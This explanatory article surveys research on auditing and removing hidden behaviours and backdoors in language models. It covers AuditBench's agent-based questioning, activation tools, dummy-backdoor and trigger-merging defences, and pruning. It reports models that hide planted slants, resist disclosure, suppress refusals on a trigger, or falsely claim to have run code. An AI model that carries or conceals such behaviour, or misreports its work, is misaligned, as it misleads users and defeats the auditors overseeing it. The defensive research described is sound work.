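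These controls had been trained to behave well in the same situations, which may have made them slower to learn the opposite. But the method also worked when Kane and colleagues compared the unaltered Qwen3-14B with seven models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours. All seven learned faster than the original, even though the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviour. For a model that opposed AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment. Kane and colleagues chose these seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly, so subtler cases may be harder.

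The method also identified a habit that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the trainable weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for this habit but 0.00 for lashing out or recommending hard drugs, which the same search had failed to provoke.

For a virtual prompt, the examiner would have to guess the behaviour closely enough to write examples of it. Any one slant, such as "negative about Joe Biden", is easy to describe, but there are thousands of them, and each needs its own training runs. The test also doesn't reveal the trigger scenario. It could be useful after a comparison of activations has pointed to a topic, because the examiner would then have a short list of slants to try. Kane and colleagues have not yet measured how often their method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

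### Questioning the model

AuditBench shows how much an examiner can learn mainly by talking to a model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half from synthetic documents that described it.

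The examiner was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The agent did best with a tool that has the examined model continue plain text instead of answering a user. A helper model writes many different openings, the examined model completes them, and the agent reads the results. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. The rate was 53.2% with a tool that had the examined model write the user's next message, and 51.6% with one that had it continue an answer someone else had begun. These gains depended on the helper model, since the agent did no better than with ordinary chat when it had to write the openings itself.

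Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent identified behaviours much more often in models trained on descriptions than in models trained on demonstrations. With the best tool, it succeeded in 83% to 87% of attempts on models trained on descriptions. If the overall figure of 58.0% gives each kind of model equal weight, the rate for models trained on demonstrations was about 31%. One likely reason is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when it continues plain text. Virtual prompts belong in the harder group, because Yan and colleagues' poisoned examples demonstrate the slant without describing it. All the models also had extra training against disclosing their behaviour, and the more effective version of this training lowered the success rates further.

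Tools that examine a model's activations helped less. On the easier models trained on descriptions, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on comparable models trained on demonstrations they made almost no difference. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The agent overlooked or failed to interpret useful evidence from some tools, so a more capable examiner might do better with the same tools.

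Success also depended on how often a behaviour came up. Using ordinary chat, the agent found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but found its habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. A slant on one politician would be even harder to find, because the agent might never ask about that person.

Asking a model directly about its backdoor is unreliable, as the experiments on self-description showed. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training that teaches a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and state its trigger. This requires someone who controls the model and wants to find the trigger, so it is more useful to a developer than to a customer.

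### Removing what is found

A trained-in instruction is comparatively simple to remove if the developer knows which topic it affects. For example, adding ordinary answers about Biden to the training data weakened the slant roughly in proportion to their number. A backdoor with an unknown trigger is harder to remove, such as the one for insecure code that survived ordinary safety training.

Pruning, which deletes some of a model's components or sets some of its weights to zero, does not reliably remove a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried it in the hope that a backdoor would occupy a small part of the network. For backdoors that suppress refusals, deleting half the attention heads or feed-forward layers at least halved the success rate, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. For backdoors that produce negative sentiment, pruning reduced general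 knowledge about as much as it weakened the backdoor. When they removed 90% of the weights, the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test, but the negative sentiment became more frequent.

#### Planting a second backdoor

A more promising approach, which Huang and colleagues used on software agents, is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why this works in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They planted pairs of backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, and measured how each trigger shifted the activations. In the later layers, two triggers of the same kind shifted the activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different kinds, such as a nonsense word and a Shakespearean style, the similarity was still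 0.6 to 0.8. Training a model to resist one trigger should therefore weaken the others.

The defender first trains the model on 200 examples to comply with harmful requests that contain a chosen word, then on another 200 to refuse such requests. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger, which the defender did not know.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence (%) | Training on refusals only (%) | Second backdoor, then removal (%) |
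|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |

The model's other answers remained as good as before, except in a Mistral model, where their quality fell somewhat. The method also worked on three unknown backdoors at once, and on backdoors that made a model insult the user before answering.

However, the defender has to know what kind of harm to expect. A second backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that produced compliance with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors at once to cover different harms, but this would take more computation and might damage the model. They haven't tested the defense against an attacker who designs a backdoor to shift the activations in an unusual direction.

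#### Immunising a model during training

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a defence that doesn't require guessing the harm. The defender adds four meaningless triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", to the instruction-tuning data. Each appears in 1% of the examples and is paired with its own string of random words. The model learns the attacker's backdoor along with the defender's four, and they become partly entangled, so the defender's triggers sometimes produce the attacker's behaviour. A second round of training uses 128 examples that the defender has checked by hand, with and without the known triggers, to reward normal answers and penalise the random words.

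Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of the training data to make models rude or unhelpful in response to four kinds of trigger. In Llama2-7B, the defence reduced the rate of rude answers to the attacker's triggers from 84–96% to less than 1%, and the rate of needless refusals from about 87% to 2–4%. A test with a trigger that could occur in an ordinary request showed the same pattern.

The defence reduced the quality of the stronger Qwen3-8B. In the experiments on rudeness, an AI judge accepted 77% to 81% of the defended models' answers to ordinary requests, compared with 90% for a model that had never been poisoned. Poisoning alone had lowered the acceptance rate to between 78% and 85%, so the defence caused only part of the loss.

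The defense is also sensitive to the number of triggers used. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, four triggers reduced rude answers almost to zero, but with six, the attack succeeded between 39% and 97% of the time. Kim and Lee think that too much variety teaches the model to respond to anything odd in a request, including the attacker's trigger. A defender who does not know that trigger could not measure this failure directly.

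The two methods suit different defenders. Kim and Lee's method has to be part of the instruction tuning, so it can't help a company that downloads a finished model. Iwahana and colleagues' method can repair a downloaded model, but only if the company can name the harm. Both have mostly removed behaviour that is easy to recognise, such as insults, refusals and compliance with dangerous requests. To confirm that a subtle slant had gone, the defender would also need to test the model on the right topic and know what a fair answer looks like.
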